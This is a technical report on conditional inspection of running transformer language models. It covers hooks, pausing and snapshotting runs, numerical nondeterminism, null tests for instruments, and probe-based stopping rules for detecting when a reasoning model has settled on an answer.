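# Pausing and Probing a Running Neural Network: Conditional Inspection and Its Observer Effects

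## What it means to inspect a running network

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate values, and anyone who runs the network on their own hardware can copy those values during the computation. Researchers use this access to study language models. In conditional inspection, they let a model run until some internal condition holds, pause it, and then read the paused state, ask the model a question, or change one of the values and let the run continue. They usually want to learn how the unperturbed model computes, meaning the model without interference. But each step of the inspection can alter the computation or affect which computations get examined. An observer effect is any difference that the inspection causes between an inspected run and the same run left alone.

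### How a transformer produces a token

Almost all current large language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind study of a 7-billion-parameter model, write the core of the computation in a few lines. Each token position starts with a vector z(0) that represents the token. A stack of layers then adds to this vector, so that after layer l

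z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here a(l) is the output of the layer's attention part and m(l) is the output of its MLP, a small feed-forward network. The running vector z is the residual stream. The MLP reads the stream only at its own position, while attention also reads the streams at earlier positions. Information therefore moves between positions only through attention, and only from earlier positions to later ones. After the last layer, the network rescales z and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

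*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) did much to shape the view of the residual stream as a shared channel. *Talking Heads*, a later study of two language models, found a concrete case in which early layers write a feature into a small subspace of the stream and later layers read it. Because the formula adds each layer's output to the stream, a copy of z(l) contains the sum of everything the earlier layers have contributed at that position, and a change to z(l) reaches every layer after it.

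The surrounding software then picks a token, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or a random draw from the distribution (sampling), appends it to the text, and runs the network again. At each position, attention computes two vectors, a key and a value, which later positions use. These vectors do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache and reuses them instead of recomputing them. Pausing a language model is practical because the state of a run between tokens consists of a few stored objects: the text so far, the cache, the settings, and the state of the random number generator. A snapshot is everything needed to resume the run exactly, and a fork is a second run started from a snapshot so that tests do not affect the original.

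An observer can attach at almost any point along this path, including the residual stream between layers, the output of an attention block or an MLP, the cache, the logits, and the choice of token. The internal numbers and vectors at these points are called activations. The usual tool is a hook, a piece of code that the software calls when the computation reaches a given point. The documentation for *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, a function in the widely used neural network library PyTorch, describes a hook that runs each time a module has computed its output. If the hook returns a value, that value replaces the output; otherwise, the output passes through unchanged.

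### Four acts that share the name "probing"

In research papers, "probing" can mean several things. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) groups two methods under internal states. One trains a small network to detect whether an intermediate answer is correct. The other inserts a prompt that makes the model produce a trial answer and measures the model's confidence in it. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) also uses "probes" as a verb for appending a suffix that makes the model answer early. The trained network reads a computation that was happening anyway, while the inserted text starts a new one. From here on, "probe" refers only to a small model trained to predict some property from a network's activations, and related methods have other names.

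Recording is meant to copy activations without changing the run. It takes extra time and memory, and depending on how the instrument works, it may change the last digits of computed values. The hook that copies an activation can also overwrite it, so a recording hook that returns a value by mistake changes the run. PyTorch's global hooks, which attach to every module at once, come with a warning that they are meant only for debugging and profiling.

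Pausing stops the run when the recorded activations meet a condition. Nothing inside the model continues during the pause, so a run resumed from a complete snapshot should continue as it would have without the pause. This is harder to ensure when the model is using outside tools, because a website or another program can keep changing in the meantime. Pausing mainly affects the sample, since the researcher sees the runs that met the condition, at the moment they met it. These runs may differ from the others in ways unrelated to the research question.

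Asking the model a question means adding text to its input. The added tokens get their own keys and values, every later position can attend to them, and the model predicts the next token from a different text. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short and append a phrase that prompts the model for its final answer. They call the phrase "a soft intervention" because it pushes the model to commit to an answer when it might have kept deliberating. Asking on a fork protects the original run, but the reply is still not a reading of that run, because the model produced it in response to the question.

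Altering an activation is an intervention in the strict sense. Patching replaces an activation with one taken from another run. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, an average, or a value resampled from other inputs. Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream. The change can affect everything downstream, and the network may never produce the altered activation on ordinary inputs.

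### The probe effect and the breakpoint

Programmers faced the same difficulty long before anyone inspected a neural network. A debugger is a program for examining another program as it runs. According to its manual, GDB, a widely used debugger, can start a program, stop it on specified conditions, examine what has happened, and change things to try out a correction. A breakpoint stops the program at a chosen place in the code. A conditional breakpoint has an expression attached, which GDB evaluates each time the program reaches that place. A watchpoint stops the program whenever the value of an expression changes, wherever in the code that happens.

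This works well with ordinary sequential programs. *Instant Replay*, a paper submitted in 1986, describes the usual cycle, in which a programmer runs the program until the error shows, guesses at the causes, adds breakpoints to gather more information, and runs it again. The cycle depends on the second run being the same as the first, and sequential programs are usually deterministic.

The behaviour of a concurrent program, in which several threads of execution run at once, can depend on which thread reaches a shared resource first. Code inserted to observe the program takes time to run, which can change that order. J. Gait described this problem in a 1986 paper, *A Probe Effect in Concurrent Programs*. The probe effect is an unintended change in a system's behaviour caused by measuring it. Sometimes a fault disappears when the programmer attaches a debugger, because the extra code delays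 one of two threads that had been blocking each other. Song and Lee (2014) tested for the effect in *On the existence of probe effect in multi-threaded embedded programs*. They took the trace of an instrumented run, removed the instrument's overhead in a simulation, and inferred the order of events the program would have followed without the instrument.

The observer effect in a neural network is related to this, though the mechanism is mostly different. A transformer's equations contain no clock, so a delay between two layers does not by itself change the result. Other features of debuggers carry over more directly. How much monitoring slows a program depends on how the monitoring is implemented. According to GDB's *Setting watchpoints*, a software watchpoint that tests a variable after every step makes a program hundreds of times slower, while a hardware watchpoint causes no slowdown. The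 test that decides whether to stop can also affect the program. The GDB manual notes that break conditions can have side effects and may even call functions in the program under study. Similarly, if a researcher has the model produce trial answers to decide when to pause, and the trial text stays in the context or the cache, the check changes the run.

The analogy with a debugger fails at the condition itself. AMD's *Break Conditions*, a copy of the GDB manual's page, defines a condition as a Boolean expression in the programming language, and the program stops only if it is true. A programmer can write "stop when balance is below zero" because the program has a variable called balance whose value the debugger can look up. A neural network has no variable called "has settled on an answer". Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review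 by some thirty researchers, point out that networks do not divide naturally along their architectural parts, and that single neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of feature. Attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, are polysemantic too. So the researcher trains a probe to detect the property and stops the network when the probe's score crosses a threshold. The comparison with the threshold is exact, but the score is an estimate that can be high when the property is absent and low when it is present. Sharkey and colleagues also stress that a probe detects a correlation with the property, which may not be anything the network itself uses.

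### Interventions as do(Z = z′)

McGrath and colleagues borrow notation from causal inference to distinguish what a network computed from what it computed after someone intervened. A structural causal model has exogenous variables U, whose values come from outside the model; endogenous variables V, whose values are determined by other variables; a set of deterministic functions F, one for each endogenous variable; and a probability distribution P(u) over the exogenous variables. For a transformer, the input text is exogenous, the activations and logits are endogenous, and the causal graph is the graph of the computation. McGrath and colleagues note that this does not imply the network has learned a causal model of the world. When the model covers a whole stretch of generated text, the random draws used in sampling are also exogenous variables.

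In an ordinary run, a function computes the activation Z from its inputs. The intervention do(Z = z′) replaces that function with the constant z′, and the change propagates downstream. Y(u | do(Z = z′)) is the value that an output Y then takes in context u. Subtracting the ordinary value Y(u) gives the total effect of the change.

In these terms, the four acts have distinct effects. Recording, if it works as intended, adds a copy that nothing in the network depends on. Pausing leaves each run's functions unchanged but narrows the set of contexts u that the researcher examines. Asking a question changes u. Only altering an activation replaces one of the network's own functions, so the researcher then observes the behaviour of the modified model.

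How much the modification matters has to be measured, and the result can be surprising. McGrath and colleagues gave their model prompts that called for a fact, and ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on 15 other prompts. Ablating an important layer often did less damage than the layer's own direct contribution to the output would suggest. When they ablated layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the right answer than it had in the intact run, which made up part of the loss. Someone who measured only the total effect would have underestimated layer 18's importance and missed the change in layer 20.

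### The running example: a model that has settled on its answer

The example used throughout this report is a reasoning model, a language model that writes out a long stretch of working before it replies. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) describes the usual format, in which the working is enclosed between two markers and followed by a solution. Suppose the model is partway through a long problem. After each sentence of the working, a probe reads the activations and estimates whether the model has already settled on its final answer. When the probe's output satisfies a stopping rule, the software pauses the run and takes a snapshot. The researcher wants to know whether the model really had settled on its answer, and whether the remaining reasoning would have made any difference.

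Research groups have built most of this already, largely to save computation. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), a probe estimates whether each intermediate answer is correct, and the reasoning ends at the first answer whose score exceeds a threshold. Being correct differs from having settled on an answer, since a model can settle firmly on a wrong one. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to detecting when a model has settled. It describes probes trained on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two large models with public weights, to predict which of four options the model would finally choose. Linear probes reading the activation at a single token barely beat chance. Attention probes, which learn to weight and pool activations across the whole text so far, succeeded. On MMLU-Redux, whose exam questions mostly call for recall, the probes could often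 predict the final choice from the start of the reasoning, well before a second language model reading the text could. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of the probes and the second model rose at more similar rates as the reasoning progressed.

Scalena and colleagues count an answer as "settled" when the model would already give its final answer, with confidence above a set level, if its reasoning were cut short. They test this by forcing an answer after each sentence and comparing it with the one the model gives after the full reasoning. In most runs, most of the rise in confidence happens at a single sentence, and they call that point the commitment boundary. It falls 43 to 68% of the way through the reasoning for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset, and only 13 to 23% of the way through for Google's gemma-4-26B. Forcing an answer at every sentence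 takes a lot of compute, so they trained attention probes to recognise the stage from activations alone, using labels that came from the forced answers. The probes can read a run without interrupting it, but "settled" still refers to what the model would answer if it were interrupted.

The probes can fire before the boundary or miss it entirely. On held-out mathematics problems from the dataset used in training, the probe for gpt-oss-20b fired early in 6% of runs and never missed the boundary. The probe for gemma-4-26B fired early in 16% of runs and missed the boundary in 25%. On other datasets, the probe for a third model, Qwen3-14B, fired early in up to 21% of runs.

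Two of the runs that Boppana and colleagues describe show what an observer might find by pausing a model. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one option stayed above 90% from the beginning. Asked about a line of Python 3 code, the model leaned towards the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer climbed to 90%. At step 38 the model began to discuss the difference between the two versions, and both its reasoning and the probe's prediction switched to another option. An observer using a 90% threshold could have paused this second run before step 38 and recorded the Python 2 answer as settled, although the model later abandoned it.

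## Recording, pausing and resuming a run

To pause DeepSeek-R1 before step 38 of the Python problem, an observer needs software that copies activations while the model writes, computes the probe's score from them, and pauses the run once the score passes 90%. Copying and pausing are routine, but resuming the run exactly as it would have continued is harder, because a difference in only the last digits of the model's internal values can change what it writes.

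### Copying an activation

The simplest instrument is a PyTorch forward hook on one layer that copies the layer's output and returns nothing. The hook must copy the output because, if it only keeps a reference, a later operation that writes into the same memory will also change the saved activation.

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, point out that a hook can read only the values that enter or leave a module, the unit into which PyTorch code divides a network. Their system, DMI-Lib, lets the user insert a copying step almost anywhere in the model's code. But it cannot copy the attention weights of a model that uses FlashAttention, a fast attention routine that never writes the full table of weights to memory. Anyone who needs those weights has to modify the routine or switch to a slower one, and either choice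 changes how the computation runs.

Recording everything also takes a lot of space. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) describes a case with 1,500 tokens, 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per vector. At two bytes per number, one kind of activation takes about 1.97 GB, and storing attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream takes about 5.9 GB. A probe that reads the residual stream after a single layer needs only an eightieth of the first figure, about 25 MB, so someone who knows in advance which layer matters can record for a long time.

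### Stopping between tokens or between layers

Pausing is easiest between tokens, because the forward pass for the last token has ended and the software only has to delay the next one. The paused state consists of the few stored objects listed in the previous section. An observer who checks the probe after each sentence always pauses between tokens.

A hook can also pause a forward pass partway through by not returning. If it pauses after layer l, the residual stream z(l) exists for the current token, but no later layer has read it. Only the layers up to l have added their entries for this position to the key-value cache. An observer who wants to change z(l) before later layers read it has to do so at this point. Saving the state mid-pass is awkward because the snapshot must also contain z(l) and the layer number, and the software needs some way to start a pass at layer l + 1. It is usually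 simpler to save the state at the previous token boundary and repeat the pass with a hook that makes the change at layer l.

Pausing between layers is even harder in serving engines, the programs that run models for many users at once. They compute many requests in one forward pass, so pausing one request between layers pauses all of them. They also use CUDA graphs, recorded sequences of operations that the GPU replays as a unit. The Python code that would call an ordinary hook does not run during a replay.

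An observer can also end the pass early, which NNsight, a Python library for reading and changing activations, supports directly. According to *NNsight Best Practices*, a guide from NDIF, the project that maintains the library, stopping once the needed layer has run often makes the work two to five times faster. A run stopped this way cannot resume, because without the later layers there are no logits and no next token. Early stopping therefore suits an observer who already has the finished text and wants activations from it. The guide also says that code must request activations in the order the model computes them, so requesting layer 2 before layer 1 causes an error.

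### What a snapshot has to contain

A snapshot taken between tokens should include the token IDs, because the same text can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way. It should also include the key-value cache. The software could rebuild the cache from the tokens, but the rebuilt values may differ slightly from the originals, for reasons explained below. If the run uses sampling, the snapshot also needs the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator. Sharing a generator among several requests makes a run harder to reproduce, because the next draw depends on what the other requests have already drawn. SGLang, an open-source serving engine, avoids this problem by accepting a separate seed for each request, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes.

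The snapshot should also record the number format, the software version, the type and number of GPUs, and the batch composition (which other requests the engine was processing and how long they were). None of these appears in the transformer's equations, but they can all affect the last digits of its results.

If monitoring is to continue after the pause, the observer also has to save the monitor's state. Boppana and colleagues, for example, trained attention probes that pool activations across the whole text so far. If those activations are lost, the same probe would give different scores after the run resumes, and the run might pause at a different place.

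Several forks can share one copy of the cache and store only their own additions, because the keys and values of earlier tokens stay fixed as the text grows. This saves memory, but if a test changes a cached key or value, the change affects every run that shares it, so each fork then needs its own copy.

### What the instruments allow and what they cost

NNsight lets the user work with almost any module in ordinary Python. With pyvene, another library for PyTorch models, the user lists the layers, token positions and kind of intervention in a configuration. Both suit research on a machine that the observer controls. vLLM Hook brings similar functions to vLLM, a widely used serving engine. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passive programming, which saves selected activations, from active programming, which alters them. The user names the layers and attention heads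 in a configuration file. In the standard workflow, analysis comes after generation, so a user who wants to stop a run partway has to add code to do so.

Yu and colleagues timed several of these instruments on an H100 GPU with three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. They ran 500 requests from each of two sets of real conversations and moved every recorded activation to main memory. The table gives the extra time relative to the same software without instruments.

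| Instrument | One hook per layer, plus two at the output | Seven hooks per layer |
|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | 1.0–3.3% (average 1.9%) | 0.4–6.8% (average 3.6%) |
| Hugging Face's built-in outputs, read step by step | 20.0–42.5% (average 29.1%) | not available |
| PyTorch hooks | between the figures above and below | 34.0–59.8% (average 46.9%) |
| NNsight | 21.4–57.2% (average 39.1%) | 54.1–71.2% (average 62.3%) |

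These figures come from the developers of the fastest system in the table and describe heavy recording. Copying one vector per sentence will slow a run much less. When Yu and colleagues replaced DMI-Lib's GPU buffer with Python callbacks, the overhead per generated token rose from about 5% to 64%. Nearly all the increase came from slower computation, because the callbacks prevented the engine from replaying its CUDA graphs.

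The same thing happened to the first version of vLLM Hook. At one request per second, users waited 152 to 252 milliseconds for the first token, compared with 12 to 34 milliseconds without vLLM Hook. The newer Version 1 builds the copying step into the CUDA graphs by default and uses PyTorch hooks only in eager mode, where Python launches each operation separately. Ko and colleagues describe the remaining overhead as small but give no measurements, and Yu and colleagues timed only the older version.

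DMI-Lib is fast because the GPU copies activations into a buffer and keeps running while a separate thread moves the data to main memory. This is ideal for recording, but it makes pausing harder because the model may have generated several more tokens by the time the observer's code computes a score. The observer can make the engine wait at each checkpoint, which loses some of the speed, or let the run continue and then rewind it by deleting the later tokens and their cache entries. Rewinding a sampled run also requires the state of the random number generator at the earlier token.

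Recording can also fall behind. When Yu and colleagues enabled 325 hooks at once, the connection between GPU and main memory could not keep up, and the runs took 575 to 726% longer. By default, DMI-Lib lets the run slow down. An alternative policy leaves some requests unrecorded, which cut the overhead in one test from 692% to 56%. One of this policy's built-in rules drops the most recently added requests first, so the gaps in the record are not random. An observer who uses this policy should keep a list of the dropped requests, because a condition cannot trigger on an activation the system never recorded.

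### How copying a value can change the next token

Computers store most of a network's values as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Each addition rounds its result, so the order of additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for language models. The next number after 1 in bfloat16 is 1.0078125. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078125, so the total rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives 1.0 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1.0 again. In FP32, a 32-bit format with far more digits, both orders give the same result.

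Suppose a model is choosing its next token, and exact arithmetic would give "so" a logit of 5.00 and "wait" a logit of 5.01. Bfloat16 has eight significant binary digits, so its values between 4 and 8 are 0.03125 apart. The 5.01 rounds to 5.00, and the two tokens tie. Greedy decoding then needs a tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the token with the lower ID, and suppose this selects "so". If a different order of additions produces 5.02 instead of 5.01, the logit is above the midpoint of 5.015625 and rounds up to 5.03125, so the model writes "wait". The two runs then continue from different texts, and one may reconsider an answer that the other keeps.

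Sampling reduces this effect at any single token. If "so" and "wait" shared all the probability, going from a tie to a gap of 0.03125 would change the split from 50–50 to about 49.2–50.8, and the same random draw would select a different token in about 0.8% of cases. But such small chances add up over thousands of tokens.

Yuan and colleagues report a case in which two runs on the same question diverged. At the point of divergence, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The first pair corresponds to a logit gap of 0.125, which is one bfloat16 step for logits between 16 and 32, and the second pair is practically a tie.

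A hook that only copies values can still change a model's output by altering how the software groups operations. Compilers speed up a network by fusing neighbouring operations, so that an intermediate result stays in the processor and can keep its 32-bit precision. A copying step between those operations forces the software to write the value to memory in bfloat16 and read it back with less precision. Yu and colleagues compared the output of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model running on vLLM, bit by bit with and without each hook. Copying the residual stream, the MLP activations, the attention outputs or the logits did not change the output. Copying the query and key vectors, from which the model computes its attention weights, changed the output in bfloat16 but not in FP32.

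This is good news for the running example, since its probe reads the residual stream. But the test covers one small model and one engine, and the result depends on which operations the compiler would otherwise have fused. Ko and colleagues describe vLLM Hook's passive mode as leaving generation intact, and one of its three standard components copies queries and keys. A user should check whether that component affects the output in bfloat16 before relying on it.

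Hooks can have a larger effect when they force the engine out of compiled mode and into eager mode. Eager mode may use different kernels (the small GPU programs that carry out each operation), and these may add numbers in a different order throughout the network.

### Batch size, hardware and the cache

Two runs of the same model on the same prompt can differ even when no instrument is attached. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The model produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the 103rd token, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

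Yuan and colleagues measured how much hardware and batch size affect a model's output. They ran four models with greedy decoding under all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, the outputs diverged on over 90% of 500 mathematics problems in bfloat16 and on 2.2% in FP32. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across settings was 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in FP32. The length of its answers also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, compared with about 210 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write out long reasoning. Part of that gap comes from the length limits, which were 32,768 tokens for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the others, but longer answers also give a small difference more chances to change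 the text.

The two groups explain the variation differently. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the parallel threads of a GPU, which can finish in a different order each time and so change the order of additions. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this on the grounds that the ordinary forward pass of a language model contains no operation whose result depends on which thread finishes first. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time. It attributes the variation to batch size instead. Kernels divide their sums differently depending on how many requests they process together, and on a shared server that number depends on other users' activity. When the company replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which always add in the same order, all 1,000 texts came out identical.

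The evidence favours the second explanation, at least for repeated runs on one machine. Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware and the batch size, so their results show that these factors matter, but not that thread timing does. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) also found that repeated runs in the same number format matched bit for bit once they had switched on PyTorch's deterministic settings.

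An observer who runs the model alone, on one machine and with a fixed batch, can therefore expect exact repetition. On a shared server, a slow instrument can indirectly cause the probe effect seen in concurrent programs. It delays a request, which then overlaps with different requests, and the resulting change in batch size can alter the results.

The cache raises a similar problem for forks. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of an attention kernel that sums over blocks of 32 entries. If 80 entries are in the cache and 48 are new, a kernel that handles the two groups separately needs three blocks for the cached entries and two for the new ones. A kernel that processes all 128 together needs four. The sums can differ because the entries are grouped differently. A fork that rebuilds its cache by reading the text again may therefore depart from the original run before anyone has altered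 anything. Activations collected by feeding a finished text through the model in one pass can also differ in the last digits from those the model computed while writing, and a probe score close to its threshold could cross it as a result.

### Making runs repeatable

Batch-invariant kernels have moved quickly from demonstration to ordinary use. In the original test, a job that took 26 seconds with standard vLLM took 55 seconds with the new kernels and 42 after some improvement. Less than two weeks later, LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode. vLLM now has a setting for batch invariance, and its *Batch Invariance* lists the supported NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors. Forks can share a cached prefix in SGLang's deterministic mode with two of the three supported attention software options, but not with the third, FlashInfer, according to SGLang's *Deterministic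 Inference*.

The slowdown is worst on shared servers. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that required determinism forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. The paper instead proposes verified speculation, in which the engine generates tokens with a fast method and then checks them. *Detent* (2026) claims batch-invariant serving at close to the speed of an unmodified engine. Speed is rarely the main concern for an observer with a dedicated machine.

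A deterministic mode may not cover everything that happens at a pause. *Vosti* (2026) requires every execution with the same model, configuration, prompt and sampler state to produce bitwise identical logits at every position. Its tests varied the batch size, how the engine split long prompts, the use of cached prefixes, and whether the engine read a token as part of a prompt or generated it. Both vLLM's batch-invariant mode and SGLang's deterministic mode produced mismatches. Resuming from a snapshot or starting a fork can change several of these factors at once, so both still need testing even with a deterministic mode on.

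Higher precision is another remedy. Running the whole model in FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. LayerCast, which Yuan and colleagues propose, stores the weights in 16 bits but converts them to FP32 for each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and outputs diverged in fewer than 3.4% of examples. But with either method, the observer studies a slightly different computation from the one that users of the bfloat16 model get.

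Du and colleagues offer a less compute-intensive way to see where a run is fragile. They compared bfloat16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on 100 mathematics problems with the small model TinyLlama. The outputs differed on 59, and in 30 of those the two leading tokens were exactly tied in bfloat16 at the point of divergence. The median gap between the top two tokens at that point was about 0.00001, against 5.9 in comparable runs that agreed. The rounding error built up over the model's 22 layers was about the same in both groups, so whether the outputs differed depended mainly on the size of this gap. An observer can log the gap at every token with very little extra computation and treat near-ties as places where an inspected run and an undisturbed one could diverge by accident.

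### A null test for the instrument

A null test measures how the instrument affects a run when the observer does nothing with it. The bitwise comparison by Yu and colleagues is one form. A fuller version measures the difference between runs with and without the instrument and compares it with the variation among repeated runs without the instrument.

The observer first chooses a set of prompts like those in the real study and fixes the model, number format, hardware and batch composition. The plain runs should use the engine in its normal mode, with compilation and CUDA graphs on if the study is about the model as people use it. On a shared server, plain and instrumented runs should alternate so that a busy hour does not affect only one group.

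The most sensitive way to compare runs is to give every run the same fixed text and compare the logits at each position. This reveals small numerical differences before they can make the texts diverge. The models then generate freely. Two measures from Yuan and colleagues suit this step: the position of the first token at which two runs differ, and the spread in the top token's probability before that position. The observer should also record whether the probe triggers at the same token in each run.

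If the plain runs repeat exactly, any difference in the instrumented runs comes from the instrument or from the mode it forces on the engine. If the plain runs vary, the observer needs a statistical comparison. With five plain and five instrumented runs, one can compute how much more the runs differ between the two groups than within them, then repeat the calculation for every other way of splitting the ten runs into two fives. There are 126 splits in total, so the true split would give the largest value by chance with a probability of 1 in 126, or about 0.8%.

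If the test finds a difference, two more runs help to locate the cause, one in eager mode without a hook and one in eager mode with a hook that copies nothing. If the run without a hook already differs from the plain run, the change of mode is responsible, and a different hook will not help. If the test finds no difference, the observer should confirm that the test can detect one, for instance by using a hook that shifts a single activation by one bfloat16 step.

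The right measure depends on what the observer wants to conclude. Du and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct produced identical text in bfloat16 and FP16 on only 26% of a set of programming problems, but the two versions of the program either both passed or both failed on 97.6%. On school mathematics problems, changing the format changed whether the final answer was correct in 19% of cases. A difference in wording may therefore matter more in some tasks than in others.

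Pausing and forking need their own null tests. To test pausing, the observer pauses a run, saves it, resumes it without reading or changing anything, and compares the result with an uninterrupted run. For the model that seems to have settled on its answer, each altered fork also needs an unaltered fork from the same snapshot, run in a batch of the same size. If the unaltered forks already end in different answers, a changed answer in a single altered fork doesn't show that the alteration caused the change. The observer then has to compare how often each answer appears across many forks of both kinds.

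## Choosing the condition and the stopping rule

An observer who can reliably pause and resume a run must still decide when to pause it. In the Python problem, a 90% threshold would have paused the run too early. The observer chooses a signal, the number the software computes at each step, and a stopping rule, which turns the sequence of numbers into a decision. Most of the evidence on both comes from research on early exit, where the goal is to end a model's reasoning once further reasoning would not change the answer.

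### What to watch

A probe score can track almost any property for which someone has labelled examples, and the software can compute it without adding text to the run. What it tracks depends on the labels. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) trained the same classifier twice, once to predict whether the model's current answer was correct and once to predict whether stopping now was safe, meaning that it would not lose a correct answer that the full reasoning would have reached. The two labels differ only where the current and final answers are both wrong. On mathematics problems with two Qwen3 models, token savings were 3.6 to 9.7 percentage points lower with the correctness label, because it discouraged stopping on problems the model would get wrong anyway. That classifier read the model's outputs, but probes also depend on the choice of label, so an observer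 who wants to know when a model has settled needs examples labelled for settling rather than for correctness.

A sparse autoencoder offers a signal that needs no labels. This network learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called features, chosen from a large set. Researchers describe a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, and the observer picks a feature whose description fits the condition. The description is an interpretation, and the feature may also respond to other inputs, so the observer has to measure the feature's false alarms too.

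Output entropy, H = −Σ p(v) log p(v) summed over the vocabulary, needs no training. It is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one token. But it measures uncertainty about the next token, which may reveal little about the answer. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that entropy can be close to zero while a model is stuck repeating itself. Watching for tokens that are less probable than the entropy suggests does not help either. The software samples each token from the model's own distribution, so the average log-probability of the chosen token is −H whether or not the reasoning is sound. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) derives this result and uses log-probability only alongside other features.

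Other signals measure whether the computation has stopped changing. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, studied them in Ouro-1.4B, a looped language model that applies the same stack of layers four times. Some measure the distance or angle between the residual streams after consecutive loops. Others use the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to compare the probabilities for the possible answers after those loops. These signals need no labels, but they cannot be computed until the second loop ends, and a computation can stop changing at a wrong answer.

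Many early-exit methods count words in the text, or have the model produce trial answers and check whether these agree, without reading its activations. Trial answers are the most direct evidence of whether a model has settled, but producing them takes many extra tokens. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) requested one after every paragraph of reasoning, which added 45 to 85% to the token count of the original reasoning.

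### A condition on a feature, in code

The interpretability company Goodfire launched a hosted service called Ember that let users act on features in two Llama models. In an example from Goodfire's documentation, the user searches for a feature related to whales and then writes `variant.set_when(whale_feature > 0.75, {pirate_features[0]: 0.4})`. When the whale feature exceeds 0.75, the service strengthens a feature for talking like a pirate. A condition can also compare two features or combine several comparisons with "and" or "or".

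The interface can also abort generation with `variant.abort_when(whale_feature > 0.75)`, which raises an `InferenceAbortedException` when the condition holds. The user's program has to catch this exception. An abort ends the run, so continuing from that point requires a snapshot. A third command, `handle_when`, comes closer to a pause because it calls a user-written function and passes it information about the current state.

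The threshold of 0.75 is only an example, without a stated error rate. To choose a threshold for real use, the observer needs to know how often the feature would exceed it when the condition is absent.

### False alarms over a whole run

The simplest stopping rule pauses at the first step t at which the score s_t reaches a threshold c:

τ = min{t : s_t ≥ c}

If the score never reaches the threshold c, the run continues to its end. Each check is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a probe wrongly crosses its threshold on 0.1% of tokens, independently for each token. The chance of no false alarms in 2,000 tokens is 0.999^2000, or about 14%, so about 86% of runs of that length contain at least one. Reducing this to 1% of runs would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 200,000 tokens.

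Neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores, so real scores are not independent. If false alarms always came in blocks of 20 tokens, a 2,000-token run would have only 100 independent chances of a false alarm, and the 86% would fall to 9.5%. The observer therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate per run on whole runs, because the rate per token does not determine it. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) criticises the usual practice of scoring detectors over all tokens at once, since a detector can do well on the average token and still raise alarms late or too often. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how rare the condition is.

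### Setting the threshold from whole runs

If the observer knows how many checks a run will have, one option is to make each check stricter. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, did this for a rule that reads only text. They wanted to stop a model when a question had no answer because information was missing, and they watched for 102 phrases such as "impossible to determine". Their rule treats these phrases as a renewal process, a series of events separated by random gaps that are independent and follow one distribution. If the average gap in ordinary runs is μ tokens and its standard deviation is σ, the rule compares the number of phrases N_t in the first t tokens with the number expected:

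Z_t = (N_t − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³)

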